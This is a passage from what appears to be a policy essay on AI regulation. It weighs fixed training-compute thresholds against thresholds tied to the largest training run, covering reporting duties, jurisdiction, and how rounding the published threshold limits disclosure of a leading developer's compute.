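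Many training runs take more than three months to plan and complete. Suppose a developer starts a run of 10^26 FLOP in February, and in March a rival finishes one of 3 × 10^27. In April the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and the first developer's half-trained model is no longer covered. A law could prevent this by fixing a model's status on the day its training starts. That would be predictable but slightly unfair, because the developer would keep some duties that a newcomer with the same model would not have.

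Like other relative definitions, a threshold tied to the largest training run does not address the spread of known abilities. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the amount of compute used to train it or from its position relative to the frontier.

A developer can apply a fixed threshold using only its own figures, but a threshold tied to the largest training run also requires a competitor's figure. Most leading companies do not publish the size of their runs, and outside estimates are not accurate enough, because an error of a factor of two in the largest run moves the threshold by the same factor for everybody. A regulator would have to require the leading companies to report their totals, including those for unreleased models if the law counts them. It could not compel a company outside its jurisdiction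 to report, so an American threshold might be too low if the largest run took place in China.

The regulator would then have to publish the threshold, and anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the leader's training compute. The regulator could limit this disclosure by always rounding the threshold down to one of a few preset steps, such as 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and 3 × 10^26. Developers would still know exactly where the threshold was, but rivals would learn the leader's training compute only to within a factor of about three.
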